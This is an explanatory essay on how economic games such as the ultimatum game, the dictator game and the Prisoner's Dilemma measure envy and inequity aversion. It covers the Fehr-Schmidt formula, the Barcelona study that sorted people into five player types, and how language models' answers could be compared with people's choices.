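# Envy and inequity aversion in AI models: how their choices in economic games compare with people's

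## How games measure envy and inequity aversion

In an economic game, each player chooses from a few options under fixed rules, and the choices together determine each player's payoff, in points or money. Economists have used such games for decades to find out how much people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. Many people give up some of their own payoff to make payoffs more equal. This willingness is called inequity aversion (some papers write "inequality aversion"). It covers both a dislike of getting less than someone else, called envy, and a dislike of getting more, called guilt. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and compare their answers with people's.

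In this literature, "envy" means only a pattern of choice, which is giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who is ahead. For example, a player might turn down 20 points out of 100 so that nobody gets anything. The game records that choice but not the reason for it. The player may have felt resentment, followed a principle, hoped to teach the other side a lesson, or misread the instructions. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), the source of the standard formula for this pattern, left open why people mind unequal payoffs. People might care about equality as such, or they might be reacting to the bad intentions that an unequal offer suggests. The games also can't show whether any feeling accompanies a language model's choices.

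### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

Fehr and Schmidt's formula assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome, and the player picks the option with the highest number. For two players it runs:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

A player's utility is U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0), where x is their own payoff and y is the other player's. The α term lowers utility only when the player is behind, and the β term only when the player is ahead. A player with α = 0.5 who gets 40 while the other gets 60 values the outcome at 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30. A player with β = 0.25 who gets 60 while the other gets 40 values it at 60 − 0.25 × 20 = 55. If both parameters are zero, the formula describes someone who cares only about their own payoff.

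The envy parameter α and the guilt parameter β determine how much money a player will give up to reduce inequality. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. That threshold is three dollars at α = 0.5 and 1.25 dollars at α = 4. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the same player would throw away a dollar just to shrink the lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible, so they required β to be below 1, but they set no upper limit on α.

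Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that β, the dislike of being ahead, is never negative and never larger than α, the dislike of being behind. The second assumption draws on a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank pairs of payoffs for themselves and a comparison person. Their subjects ranked being behind well below equality, and also disliked being ahead, but less. Fehr and Schmidt wrote that people who like being ahead "clearly exist", but ruled out negative β because such people hardly change the predicted outcome of the games they were studying. Anyone trying to describe a single player, human or not, has to allow for negative β.

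The formula also assumes a standard of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt chose equal payoffs because participants in a laboratory enter as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. If one player had earned the money or needed it more, an equal split would no longer be the obvious standard.

### Refusals in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot as proposed; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt surveyed, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of offers were between 0.4 and 0.5 of the pot, only about 3 per cent were below 0.2, and responders often rejected the low ones. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers who foresaw this would offer next to nothing.

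The refusals are what make α measurable. Set the pot at 1 and call the offer s, with s below one half. A responder who accepts has s while the proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s and values the outcome at s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both with nothing, which means no money but also no gap, and a utility of exactly zero. The responder therefore accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, when s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

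A responder with α = 0.5 refuses any offer under 0.25. The threshold is 0.2 with α = 1/3, 0.3 with α = 0.75, and about 0.44 with α = 4. It never reaches one half, however strong the envy. β does not affect offers below one half, because the responder is never ahead. A responder would need a β above 1 to refuse an offer above one half, so the formula does not cover players who turn down generous offers.

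If the lowest offer a player will accept is s, we can estimate their α as s/(1 − 2s). This estimate is imprecise when envy is strong. If offers come in steps of a tenth and a player refuses 0.3 but accepts 0.4, α could be anywhere between 0.75 and 2. Small errors near the even split also change the estimate a lot, since raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.45 raises α from 2 to 4.5.

The proposer's offer is much less informative, because different motives can lead to the same offer. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half out of guilt. One with β below 0.5 would like to keep everything, but may offer close to half in case a lower offer is refused.

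Responders' refusals in the ultimatum game can reflect both a dislike of being behind and a wish to punish an unkind proposer. In an experiment by Sally Blount that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, responders received offers from either a proposer or a random device. Some refused unequal offers in both conditions, which looks like a pure dislike of being behind. But they held out for significantly more when a person had made the offer. An α estimated from ultimatum refusals therefore includes any such wish to punish, and there is no reason to expect the same value in a setting where nobody is to blame.

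### Gifts in the dictator game

The dictator game removes the responder's veto. One player, the dictator, decides how much of the pot to give the other. The dictator doesn't have to fear a refusal, so any gift has to come from some concern for the recipient, for fairness or for appearances.

A dictator who gives s (up to one half) from a pot of 1 keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. The dictator's utility is 1 − s − β(1 − 2s), which changes by 2β − 1 for each extra unit given. If β is above 0.5, giving more raises utility until the split is equal, so the dictator gives half. If β is below 0.5, giving anything lowers utility, so the dictator keeps everything. Giving more than half is always worse than giving half, because the dictator loses money and falls behind. An equal split therefore shows that β is at least 0.5, but not how far above 0.5 it is. It also provides almost no information about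 α, because a dictator with no envy and one with α = 4 will give the same amount if they have the same β.

Fehr and Schmidt cite one study in which about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half and the remaining 60 per cent gave something in between. Their formula as it stands rules out these intermediate gifts. To account for them, Fehr and Schmidt let guilt grow more than proportionally with the dictator's lead over the recipient, so that the first part of a gift relieves more guilt than the last. But a gift of 30 per cent then no longer corresponds to a single value of β. The analyst must either choose a curve for guilt first or treat the gift as a mistake by someone who truly prefers to give nothing or half.

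Offering two fixed splits at a time avoids part of the problem and lets the experimenter put the cut-off anywhere. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, reports many such choices by students in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one, the decider could have 800 units with nothing for the other player, or 400 each. The formula puts the cut-off at β = 0.5, and 22 per cent took the even split. In another, the decider could have 700 with 200 for the other player, or 600 each. The cut-off is 0.2, because the decider gives up 100 to remove a lead of 500, and 73 per cent took the even split. Different groups made the two choices, but taken at face value, the results would imply that about half the players have a β between 0.2 and 0.5.

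However, some of those 73 per cent may have cared less about closing the gap than about raising the total. Moving from 700 and 200 to 600 each raises the total from 900 to 1,200, whereas moving from 800 and 0 to 400 each leaves it at 800.

### Wanting to be ahead, and caring about the total

Inequity aversion is one of several ways of caring about someone else's payoff, and the most similar ones lead to many of the same choices. A player with a competitive preference wants to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. This player values being ahead for its own sake, so β is negative, and a lead adds to utility instead of subtracting from it as guilt would. If α is large and β is equally large but negative, the player cares almost only about the difference between the two payoffs.

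Concern for the total payoff has the opposite effect to envy. Charness and Rabin define social-welfare preferences, in which a player wants both payoffs to rise and cares more about the other player's payoff when the other player has less. In the notation used here, β is positive and α is negative, because a player who is behind still gives some weight to the other's gain.

Envy and competitive preference are hard to tell apart while the player is behind. Both lead players to refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game, and both lead to the same choice in Charness and Rabin's simplest test, where the decider received 400 either way and could give the other player 400 or 750. About 31 per cent chose 400 for the other player, and Charness and Rabin note that some of them may have been competitive. The two motives lead to different choices only when the player is ahead, so a study needs to include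 such cases to distinguish them. For example, if players receive 400 either way and can give the other player 400 or 100, an inequity-averse player gives 400 and a competitive one gives 100.

Researchers can distinguish concern for the total payoff from inequity aversion by letting a player give up money to fall behind. Charness and Rabin let deciders choose between 400 for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player. No one with an α of zero or more would take the second option, which costs the decider 25 and leaves them 375 behind. About half took it. Across all their two-player dictator choices, Charness and Rabin tested each theory on the cases where it allowed only one answer. Social-welfare preferences predicted the choice correctly in 54 of 62 cases, and inequity aversion did so in 49 of 106.

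That is a poor score for inequity aversion, but it comes from a handful of choices, and Charness and Rabin do not claim to have disproved the theory. They point out that people differ, and that Fehr and Schmidt's explanations needed only about 40 per cent of people to be inequity-averse. The score is still a reason not to infer α directly from refusals. When deciders could accept 200 with 800 for the other player, or reduce both to zero, none of 36 chose zero. By the ultimatum formula, each of them would have an α of one third or less. Only 9 per cent chose zero even when the first player had passed up 500 each to force the same choice, so the results do not establish that people refuse such offers only to punish whoever made them. Charness and Rabin therefore treat the result as limited evidence on what drives refusals elsewhere.

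### Four games with two choices

In the games so far, one player acts on the other's money. In the other family of games, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one cooperates, that player gets S and the defector gets T. S stands for "Sucker's payoff" and T for "Temptation to defect". Researchers still use these names, as in the data for *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016), which sorted people into types by their choices across many such games.

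When R is above P, the game depends on whether a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating against a cooperator (T above R), and whether a player earns more by cooperating than by defecting against a defector (S above P). The table gives an example of each game with R = 10 and P = 5. It also lists the Nash equilibria for players who care only about their own payoff and do not randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

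| Game | Ranking of payoffs | Example | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | T = 8, S = 7 | both cooperate |
| Snowdrift | T > R and S > P | T = 12, S = 7 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | R > T and P > S | T = 8, S = 3 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R and P > S | T = 12, S = 3 | both defect |

In Harmony, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* tells the usual story for Snowdrift, in which two people are in a car stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck. The Stag Hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while a hunter who goes after a hare is sure to eat. Everyone does best if all cooperate, but each has to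 trust the others to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. *Cooperating to show that you care* gives the example of a mother who relies on campmates to watch her child. The campmates would rather sleep, and the mother's worst outcome is to trust one who does.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, adds envy and guilt to the Prisoner's Dilemma by replacing the payoffs with utilities. R and P stay the same because both players get equal payoffs. A lone defector is ahead by T − S and values the outcome at T − β(T − S). A lone cooperator is behind by the same amount and values it at S − α(T − S).

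A player who is certain that the other will cooperate should cooperate too if R is at least T − β(T − S), or equivalently if β is at least (T − R)/(T − S). In the example above that threshold is 2/9, or about 0.22, so mild guilt is enough. If the player is certain that the other will defect, no amount of guilt makes cooperating worthwhile, because cooperating would leave the player behind, and envy makes that outcome worse.

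Players are seldom certain, and this is the main weakness of two-choice games as instruments. If q is the probability that the other cooperates, Hashidate's condition for cooperating is

qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)]/(T − S).

Guilt affects a player's choice in proportion to the chance that the other player cooperates, and envy in proportion to the chance that the other defects. With α = β = 0.5 and the example payoffs, a player cooperates only if q, the chance that the other cooperates, is at least 0.72. A player who defects may therefore have no guilt, or may have strong guilt but doubt that the other will cooperate. Researchers can't tell which from one choice unless they ask what the player expected or tell the player what the other will do.

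The same calculation applies to the other games. In the Stag Hunt example, a purely selfish player cooperates when the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. An α of 0.5 raises that threshold to 69 per cent, because a player who hunts the stag alone now also minds ending up with less than the other. In Snowdrift, a player who knows that the other won't shovel can shovel and get 7, while the other gets 12. If neither shovels, both get 5. A selfish player shovels, but a player with α above 0.4 prefers that neither does. Snowdrift with a known defector therefore tests envy much as the ultimatum game does, but without the insult of a low offer.

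Of the four games, Harmony is the best at exposing a competitive preference. In the example, defecting lowers a player's own score by 2 points and the other's by 3, whatever the other does. A selfish player therefore has no reason to defect, and an inequity-averse player has one only with an α above 2 and a strong expectation that the other will defect. A player who maximises the difference between their own score and the other's always defects, because T is larger than S and a lone defector finishes ahead. If the two numbers are swapped, so that T = 7 and S = 8, this player switches to cooperation, because a lone cooperator now finishes ahead. Someone who cooperates in Harmony only when S exceeds T therefore fairly clearly has a competitive preference. A player who cares only about the total cooperates in all four examples.

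### Revealed preference when nobody gets paid

All these thresholds rest on revealed preference, the method of inferring what a player prefers from what they choose when they have alternatives. A responder who turns down 20 points out of 100 ranks "nothing for either of us" above "20 for me and 80 for you". As long as the rankings from many such choices do not run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), some utility function will reproduce them. The function summarises the choices without describing what went on inside the chooser, which is why economists can apply it to firms as readily as to people.

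A researcher can fit α (aversion to having less than others) and β (aversion to having more) to a language model's choices without first deciding whether the model wants anything. The researcher describes the game in writing and treats the model's written answer as its choice. Because the answers usually vary from one run to the next, the natural measure is the share of runs that end in each choice.

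A paid participant who refuses 20 dollars loses that money, but a language model that answers "refuse" gives up nothing, because the dollars exist only as words in the prompt. The model's α therefore describes how its answers change as the stated payoffs change. Calling those answers choices is a reasonable shorthand, but an α of 0.5 does not mean that the model would accept a real loss.

Language models play these games without real money, and the evidence on how much money changes people's choices is mixed. Fehr and Schmidt cite ultimatum games in Indonesia in which the pot was worth three months of participants' income and the usual pattern of offers and refusals held. In a later experiment in India, refusals fell close to zero when the stakes were raised to as much as 40 weeks' wages. Charness and Rabin also asked students in Barcelona how they would behave in hypothetical games, and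 some of the answers suggested more inequity aversion than they had found in paid play. If people look more inequity-averse when nothing is at stake, part of any gap between a language model and paid participants may come from the payment. Comparing models with people who also answered without pay would remove that difference.

Another check, which needs no money, is whether choices are consistent. The formula implies that multiplying every payoff by ten should change no choice. It also implies that parameters from one game carry over to the next. Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing their theory by estimating each person's α and β in one experiment and checking whether they predict the same person's behaviour in another. The test works just as well for a language model. A model that refuses every ultimatum offer below 0.25 and accepts the rest has an α of 0.5. In the Snowdrift example, where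 the cut-off for α is 0.4, it should then decline to shovel if its partner is certain not to. If it shovels, the 0.5 describes only its answers to ultimatum prompts.

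## The Barcelona experiment: five groups of human players

In December 2014, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona play two-choice games against one another on tablets. Each person played many different games, so the researchers could check whether that person's choices followed one pattern across them. They sorted the players by how often they cooperated in each type of game and named the largest group "envious", although its choices fit a wish to come out ahead at least as well as a dislike of being behind.

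### What the visitors played

In every game, each player got R = 10 if both cooperated and P = 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got S, a whole number from 0 to 10, and the defector got T, a whole number from 5 to 15. These combinations make 121 games. Harmony, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma account for 16 games each, and the other 57 lie on the borders between these types or at the edge of the range. The researchers kept those 57 in the experiment and found that dropping them from the analysis did not change the results.

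The visitors played in 45 sessions, typically with 10 to 25 people in each. A session lasted between 13 and 18 rounds, and the players did not know how many there would be. In each round the software drew a new game and a new anonymous opponent for every player, so nobody could reward or punish an earlier opponent. Two randomly chosen colours stood for "cooperate" and "defect". The screen showed what the player and the opponent would each earn from every combination of colours, and players had 40 seconds to choose (they took about 15 on average). They saw the result after each round.

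Players got a lottery ticket for every 40 points they earned. The lottery had four prizes, each a 50-euro voucher for local shops. Players most often ended up with two tickets. They made 8,366 decisions, not counting 143 that the software made for missing or unresponsive players.

Players cooperated 49 per cent of the time, almost exactly the 50 per cent that equilibrium play would give across all the games. But this match hides large differences between the games. In Harmony, where equilibrium play means always cooperating, players cooperated only 80 per cent of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it means never cooperating, they did so 29 per cent of the time. The rates were 40 per cent in Snowdrift and 46 per cent in the Stag Hunt, against an equilibrium average of 50 per cent in both. (For Snowdrift this figure assumes that players randomise, since two players with no way to coordinate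 can't agree on who should shovel.)

### Sorting people by four numbers

Averages like these could come from people who all behave alike or from groups that behave differently. The researchers therefore described each person with four numbers, the share of times that person cooperated in each of the four games. Someone who always cooperated in Harmony, cooperated half the time in Snowdrift and always defected in the other two games would be (1, 0.5, 0, 0). People with similar numbers lie close together in a four-dimensional space.

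K-means clustering is a standard method of finding groups in such a space. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres. It then assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The program is given no description of an envious or a trusting player. The researchers name the clusters afterwards, by looking at them and trying to describe them.

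To choose k, the researchers used the Davies-Bouldin index, which is low when clusters are compact and far apart. For each pair of clusters, they calculated the average distance of each cluster's members from its centre, added the two averages, and divided the sum by the distance between the centres. The index is the average of each cluster's highest value. The researchers tried every k from 2 to 20, with 200 runs for each. The index was lowest at five or six clusters, and they chose five because the results varied much less from run to run.

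To check this result, they replaced everyone's decisions with random draws from the whole pool. The index no longer had a low point, so the clusters depend on how each person's choices relate to one another. Five remained the best number when they left out a random 300 of the 541 people, and it stood out more clearly when they dropped everyone's first two rounds. Repeated runs of the clustering grouped nearly the same people together. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, the average similarity between two runs was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for the randomised data. The groups did not differ significantly in age or gender.

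These checks show that the clusters are repeatable, but not that each person is in the right one. A typical participant played about 15 rounds, and so made between two and four decisions in each type of game, depending on how one counts the borderline games. A cooperation rate of 0.5 may mean that someone cooperated once in two rounds, and some people did not play all four types.

### The five groups and their rules

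After sorting the players into groups, the researchers looked at how each group had behaved in each of the 121 games and wrote down the simplest rule that fitted its behavior. The last column of the table counts the games in which that rule leads to cooperation.

| Group | Share of people | Rule | Games with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | cooperate only if S is at least T | 21 |
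| Pessimist | 21% | cooperate only if S is above P | 55 |
| Optimist | 20% | cooperate only if T is below R | 55 |
| Trustful | 17% | always cooperate | 121 |
| Undefined | 12% | cooperate about half the time in any game | no fixed set |

Optimists go for the highest payoff they could get, and pessimists choose the option with the better worst case. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues do not regard either group as rational, because neither considers how likely the other player is to cooperate. But a purely selfish player who was certain the other would cooperate would choose the larger of R and T, as optimists do. One who was certain the other would defect would choose the larger of S and P, as pessimists do. So the behavior of about two-fifths of the participants can be explained by self-interest and a firm expectation about the other player, without envy or guilt.

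The trustful group is harder to explain by selfishness, since its members cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Guilt could explain their choices, because a player with a β above 0.8 who is sure the other will cooperate would cooperate in all 64 games that belong strictly to one of the four types. The researchers chose the name because they thought these players expected cooperation from others, but they say the motive is unclear. They found no interpretation for the undefined group, which one chart in their supplement labels "Clueless".

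The rules reproduce the overall cooperation rates fairly well. If everyone had followed their group's rule exactly, people would have cooperated in 83 per cent of Harmony Games, 44 per cent of Snowdrift Games, 43 per cent of Stag Hunts and 23 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. The actual rates were 80, 40, 46 and 29 per cent.

Individual players followed the rules less closely. The researchers computed a risk-aversion score from the share of cooperative choices in Snowdrift and defections in the Stag Hunt. A perfect pessimist would score 1 and a perfect optimist 0, but the pessimists averaged 0.73 and the optimists 0.32. The score shows how much people strayed from their group's rule, but it can't confirm the sorting, which used the same choices.

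Cobo-López, Godoy-Lorite and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas*, used the same data to test how well such groups predict choices. They dropped everyone's first four rounds, which looked erratic, then fitted each model to four-fifths of the remaining decisions and used it to predict the rest. The 2016 clustering predicted 68 per cent of the held-out choices correctly. Guessing without knowing the person or the game would get about 50 per cent right, because people cooperated about half the time.

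A second model grouped the games based on the data instead of starting from the four textbook types. It reached 71 per cent, but needed about 20 groups of people, many of them small. The largest group always cooperated when S was at least T and always defected otherwise. This supports the envious rule, because Cobo-López and colleagues had not built the distinction into their model. But the analysis reuses data from the same 541 people, so it can't show whether another sample would contain the same group.

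Their best model, at 74 per cent, let each person switch between rules. Three rules were enough, and most people used a mixture of them. The envious rule was the most common by a small margin. The second led people to cooperate in about half the games, including all Harmony Games and no Prisoner's Dilemmas. The third, which accounted for about a quarter of decisions, led them to cooperate in most games but not always in Harmony. If this model is right, the 30 per cent in the table are people who lean towards the envious rule, and many people in the other groups sometimes use it too.

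### A Harmony Game where defecting always costs points

The envious rule differs most clearly from ordinary self-interest in Harmony Games where S is less than T. Suppose S = 6 and T = 8. If the opponent cooperates, the player gets 10 points by cooperating and 8 by defecting. If the opponent defects, the player gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Cooperating always earns the player more points, but a player following the envious rule still defects because S is less than T.

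One explanation is the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which subtracts α for each point a player is behind and β for each point they are ahead. The table compares a player who has α = 1 and β = 0 to a difference-maximiser, who cares only about their own payoff minus the other player's.

| Outcome for the player | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Value with α = 1, β = 0 | Value to a difference-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
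| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Player cooperates alone | 6 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Player defects alone | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Both defect | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The inequity-averse player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (10 rather than 8) and to defect against a defector (5 rather than 4). This is called an assurance game because each player will cooperate if assured that the other will. Cooperating alone is worth 6 − 2α and mutual defection is worth 5, so the game becomes an assurance game for anyone with α above 0.5.

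What this player does then depends on q, the probability that the other cooperates. With α = 1 and β = 0, cooperating is worth 10q + 4(1 − q) and defecting is worth 8q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above one third. For other values of α above 0.5 and any β from 0 to 1, the threshold is

q = (2α − 1)/(1 + 2α + 2β).

The threshold rises with envy (α) and falls with guilt (β). At α = 4 and β = 0, for example, the player defects unless the other player is at least 78 per cent likely to cooperate.

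A difference-maximiser doesn't need to predict what the other player will do. In all 121 games, defecting rather than cooperating changes the difference-maximiser's lead by T − S (here 2 points) whatever the other player chooses. A difference-maximiser therefore defects when T is larger and cooperates when S is larger. When T and S are equal, the choice doesn't affect the gap, and a player who cares even slightly about points has reason to cooperate. These choices match the envious group's rule exactly.

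A player has to care a great deal about the gap in payoffs to follow that rule in every game, whatever the other player is likely to do. Suppose a player values an outcome at their own payoff, plus g for each point they are ahead or minus g for each point they are behind. (In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, α = g and β = −g.) With S = 6 and T = 8, the player defects against a known cooperator only if g is above 1, because defecting is worth 8 + 2g and cooperating is worth 10. With S = 6 and T = 7, defecting gives up 3 points for a lead of only 1, so g has to be above 3. A player who cared less about the gap would defect in some of these games and cooperate in others.

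The data are too sparse to show how many people were that consistent. Only six of the 121 games are Harmony Games with S below T. Someone who played 15 or 16 rounds would play fewer than one of these on average, and nearly half of all participants would play none. The 161 people in the envious group would together have made roughly 120 decisions in these games. The sorting used only the four cooperation rates, so a person who cooperated in every Harmony Game and defected in every other game would probably have ended up in the same group. The evidence that the group defects when S is below T comes from pooling its members' choices.

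### What "envious" names

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues write that players in this group seem driven by "envy, status-seeking consideration, or lack of trust", and that by defecting in Harmony these players stop their opponent from getting more than they do. The researchers also compare the group's behaviour to play in an assurance game, which suggests that its members would cooperate if they trusted the other player.

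Elsewhere the paper describes something closer to competition. A chart in the supplement sums up the group's rule as "Defeats opponent". The paper links the group to the "competitive" type in earlier psychological research, but adds that these players want to earn more than their opponent, not necessarily to keep the opponent's payoff low. It also suggests that envy could mean getting satisfaction from an advantage over others. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms that is a negative β, a competitive preference that doesn't depend on being behind.

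The 2016 press release from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, *Are you Pessimistic, Optimistic, Envious or Trusting?*, went further in this direction, describing the envious as people who don't mind how much they get as long as they do better than everyone else. Anxo Sánchez, one of the researchers, gives the example of two people who can catch a deer together or rabbits alone. The envious hunter goes for rabbits, because that way they will have at least as much as the other hunter and perhaps more. Hunting rabbits fits both motives, since it protects against being behind and offers a chance to be ahead.

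If the group's members were inequity-averse in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, they must have been either very distrustful or very envious. Going by the five rules, about 64 per cent of people would cooperate in a Harmony Game with S below T. A player who knew this and felt no guilt would defect in the example above only if their α were above about 2.3. A player with an α that high would also refuse any ultimatum offer below 41 per cent of the pot. To defect with α = 1, a player would have to think cooperation about half as likely as it was. Participants could have made this mistake in the early rounds, but they saw their opponent's choice after every round and could have corrected it. Cooperation in Harmony rose only slightly over the session.

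An inequity-averse player with a very large α is almost impossible to tell apart from a competitor here. Someone determined never to end up behind would defect whenever T is above S, because a defector can then only tie or lead, and would cooperate whenever S is above T for the same reason. This rule therefore fits a person who hates falling behind and thinks the other player might defect. It also fits someone who wants to win each round, whether or not they care by how much.

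Of these explanations, a competitive preference needs the fewest assumptions, because it produces the rule whatever players expect the other to do. Letting participants see that the other player has already cooperated would test the explanations directly. With S = 6 and T = 8, an inequity-averse player would then cooperate, giving both players 10, while a strong competitor would defect, taking 8 and leaving the other with 6. The Barcelona participants always chose without knowing the other's choice, and the researchers did not report asking them what they expected.

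An American experiment had produced the same kind of behaviour more than fifty years earlier. *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games. II* (Minas, Scodel and colleagues, 1960) used a Harmony Game with R = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, so cooperating always paid 1 more than defecting. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay that revisits the experiment, reports that at least one of the two players defected in 72 per cent of plays. If the two players chose independently, nearly half of all choices were defections. Minas and colleagues attributed the defections largely to "maximization-of-difference".

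The essay presents the result as evidence that people care about relative payoffs, but its model includes only a dislike of being behind. In that model, as in the Barcelona example, defection can be the better choice only if α is above 0.5 and enough others defect. The 1960 result can therefore be interpreted in the same two ways, though it does show that defection in Harmony is not limited to one festival in Barcelona.

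Status-seeking is hard to separate from competition, since a player who wants status also wants to be ahead. But players had little chance to gain status by coming out ahead, because their opponents were anonymous and changed every round.

Misunderstanding is a more serious possibility. According to the essay on the 1960 experiment, early laboratories did not routinely check whether participants had understood the payoffs. In Barcelona, participants completed a tutorial with examples and could ask staff questions before playing, but the published transcript contains no test of understanding. Pure confusion would produce scattered choices like those of the undefined group, not a clean line at S = T. But a shortcut could produce that line, because R and P stayed the same in every round while S and T changed. A player who ignored the constant numbers and picked the colour with the larger changing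 number would follow the envious rule exactly, without caring about the opponent's payoff. Varying R and P as well would show whether players were using this shortcut.

A similar problem affects another finding that the researchers connect with competition. Across all participants, cooperation depended closely on S − T, the largest lead or deficit that a cooperator could end up with. But a selfish player who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect also goes by S − T. They compare 10 + S with T + 5, so they cooperate whenever S is above T − 5. This matches the description of the rule that Cobo-López and colleagues found alongside the envious one, which is to cooperate in all Harmony Games and never in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dependence on S − T is therefore not evidence of competitiveness in itself. The evidence for competitiveness is that the envious group switches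 to cooperation at S = T, five points higher than this selfish player would.

The wording may also have encouraged people to compete. The tutorial called the other player an "opponent", and in its first worked example the participant won 8 and the opponent 6, the same payoffs that a defector and a cooperator get when they meet in the Harmony Game above. Participants were invited to play a game called "Dr. Brain" at a festival for people who enjoy games. However, the researchers told them that there were no wrong answers and that more points meant more lottery tickets.

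The lottery made giving up points very cheap. If everyone had held two tickets, each ticket would have been worth a little under 20 cents on average, and the 2 points that a defector loses against a cooperator would have been worth less than one cent. People who would not give up a larger sum to stay ahead may have been willing to give up less than a cent.

A lottery with fixed prizes also gives players a selfish reason to lower others' scores, because every ticket someone else earns reduces their own chance of winning. This effect is far too small to explain the defections. With 541 people holding equal numbers of tickets, taking a point from an opponent helps a player about 1/541 as much as gaining one. In the worked example, a player who defects against a cooperator loses 2 points and the opponent loses 4. Even if each session had held its own draw among only ten people, the opponent's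 loss would have been worth 0.4 of a point to the defector, much less than the 2 points lost.

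## How steady human profiles are, and which human figures to compare with

The Barcelona visitors made all their choices in one sitting and in one family of games. If they would have chosen differently three months later, or in an ultimatum game, their profiles would be a poor standard for judging a language model. Experiments that tested people twice, or in several games, suggest that profiles last but don't reliably carry over from one game to another.

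### The same people in different games

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) tested whether people who cooperate in one game also cooperate in other games and at later dates. The Yale Daily News reported that they found evidence of a general tendency to cooperate. But a steady tendency to cooperate doesn't imply a steady α and β. One person may consistently cooperate out of guilt, another to raise the total payoff, and a third because they expect others to cooperate.

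*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) tests whether each person's α and β, measured in some games, predict their play in others, as Fehr and Schmidt had proposed. Seventy-two people at Royal Holloway, near London, played every role in four games. They learned no results until the end, when a random draw decided which game they were paid for. Eleven people gave answers that did not yield a single α and β, so the analysis covers the other 61.

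The researchers estimated α from ultimatum game refusals, with each person accepting or refusing each of the 21 whole-pound splits of £20. For β, they used a modified dictator game. The dictator chose 21 times between £20 with nothing for the other player and an equal payoff for both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. If a dictator is indifferent between the £20 and an equal payoff of £x, then 20 − 20β = x, so someone who switches at about £10 has a β of about 0.5. Unlike an ordinary dictator gift, this list gives a β estimate for nearly everyone.

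The predictions were close for the group as a whole. Anyone with β above 0.5 was predicted to offer half in the ultimatum game, which meant 33 people, and 29 people did offer half. But these were often different people. Of the 33 with a high β, 18 offered half (55 per cent), as did 11 of the 26 with a lower β (42 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The public-good game gave a similar result. Two players had £10 each, and every pound that one of them contributed paid 70p to both. A player who is ahead loses 30p on each pound contributed and shrinks the lead by £1, so contributing is worthwhile only if β is above 0.3. The totals again roughly match, since 20 people had a β below that and 17 people contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 contributed something.

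Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula measures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. Some of the weakness may be noise, since each person made just one ultimatum offer and one contribution, and a sample of 61 people is too small to reveal a modest relationship. Still, a language model whose ultimatum refusals don't predict its choices in Snowdrift would be no less consistent than many people.

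### Three types of student in Zurich

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, found more stability, using many more choices per person. In February 2010 they gave students in Zurich 117 choices between two divisions of money, and 174 came back in May and faced the same choices again. In 39 of the choices, the student just picked a division, sometimes when behind the other player and sometimes when ahead. In the other 78, the other player had first made a kind or unkind move, which let the researchers separate α and β from the wish to reward or punish.

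They then fitted a finite mixture model, in which everyone belongs to one of a few types, each with its own parameters. The model jointly estimates the parameters, the size of each type and each person's probability of belonging to it. This method groups people by the utility function that best explains their choices, whereas the clustering in Barcelona grouped them by how often they cooperated. The model sorted people most clearly with three types, and both the types and their members stayed much the same from February to May. With two or four types, the estimated preferences shifted between sessions.

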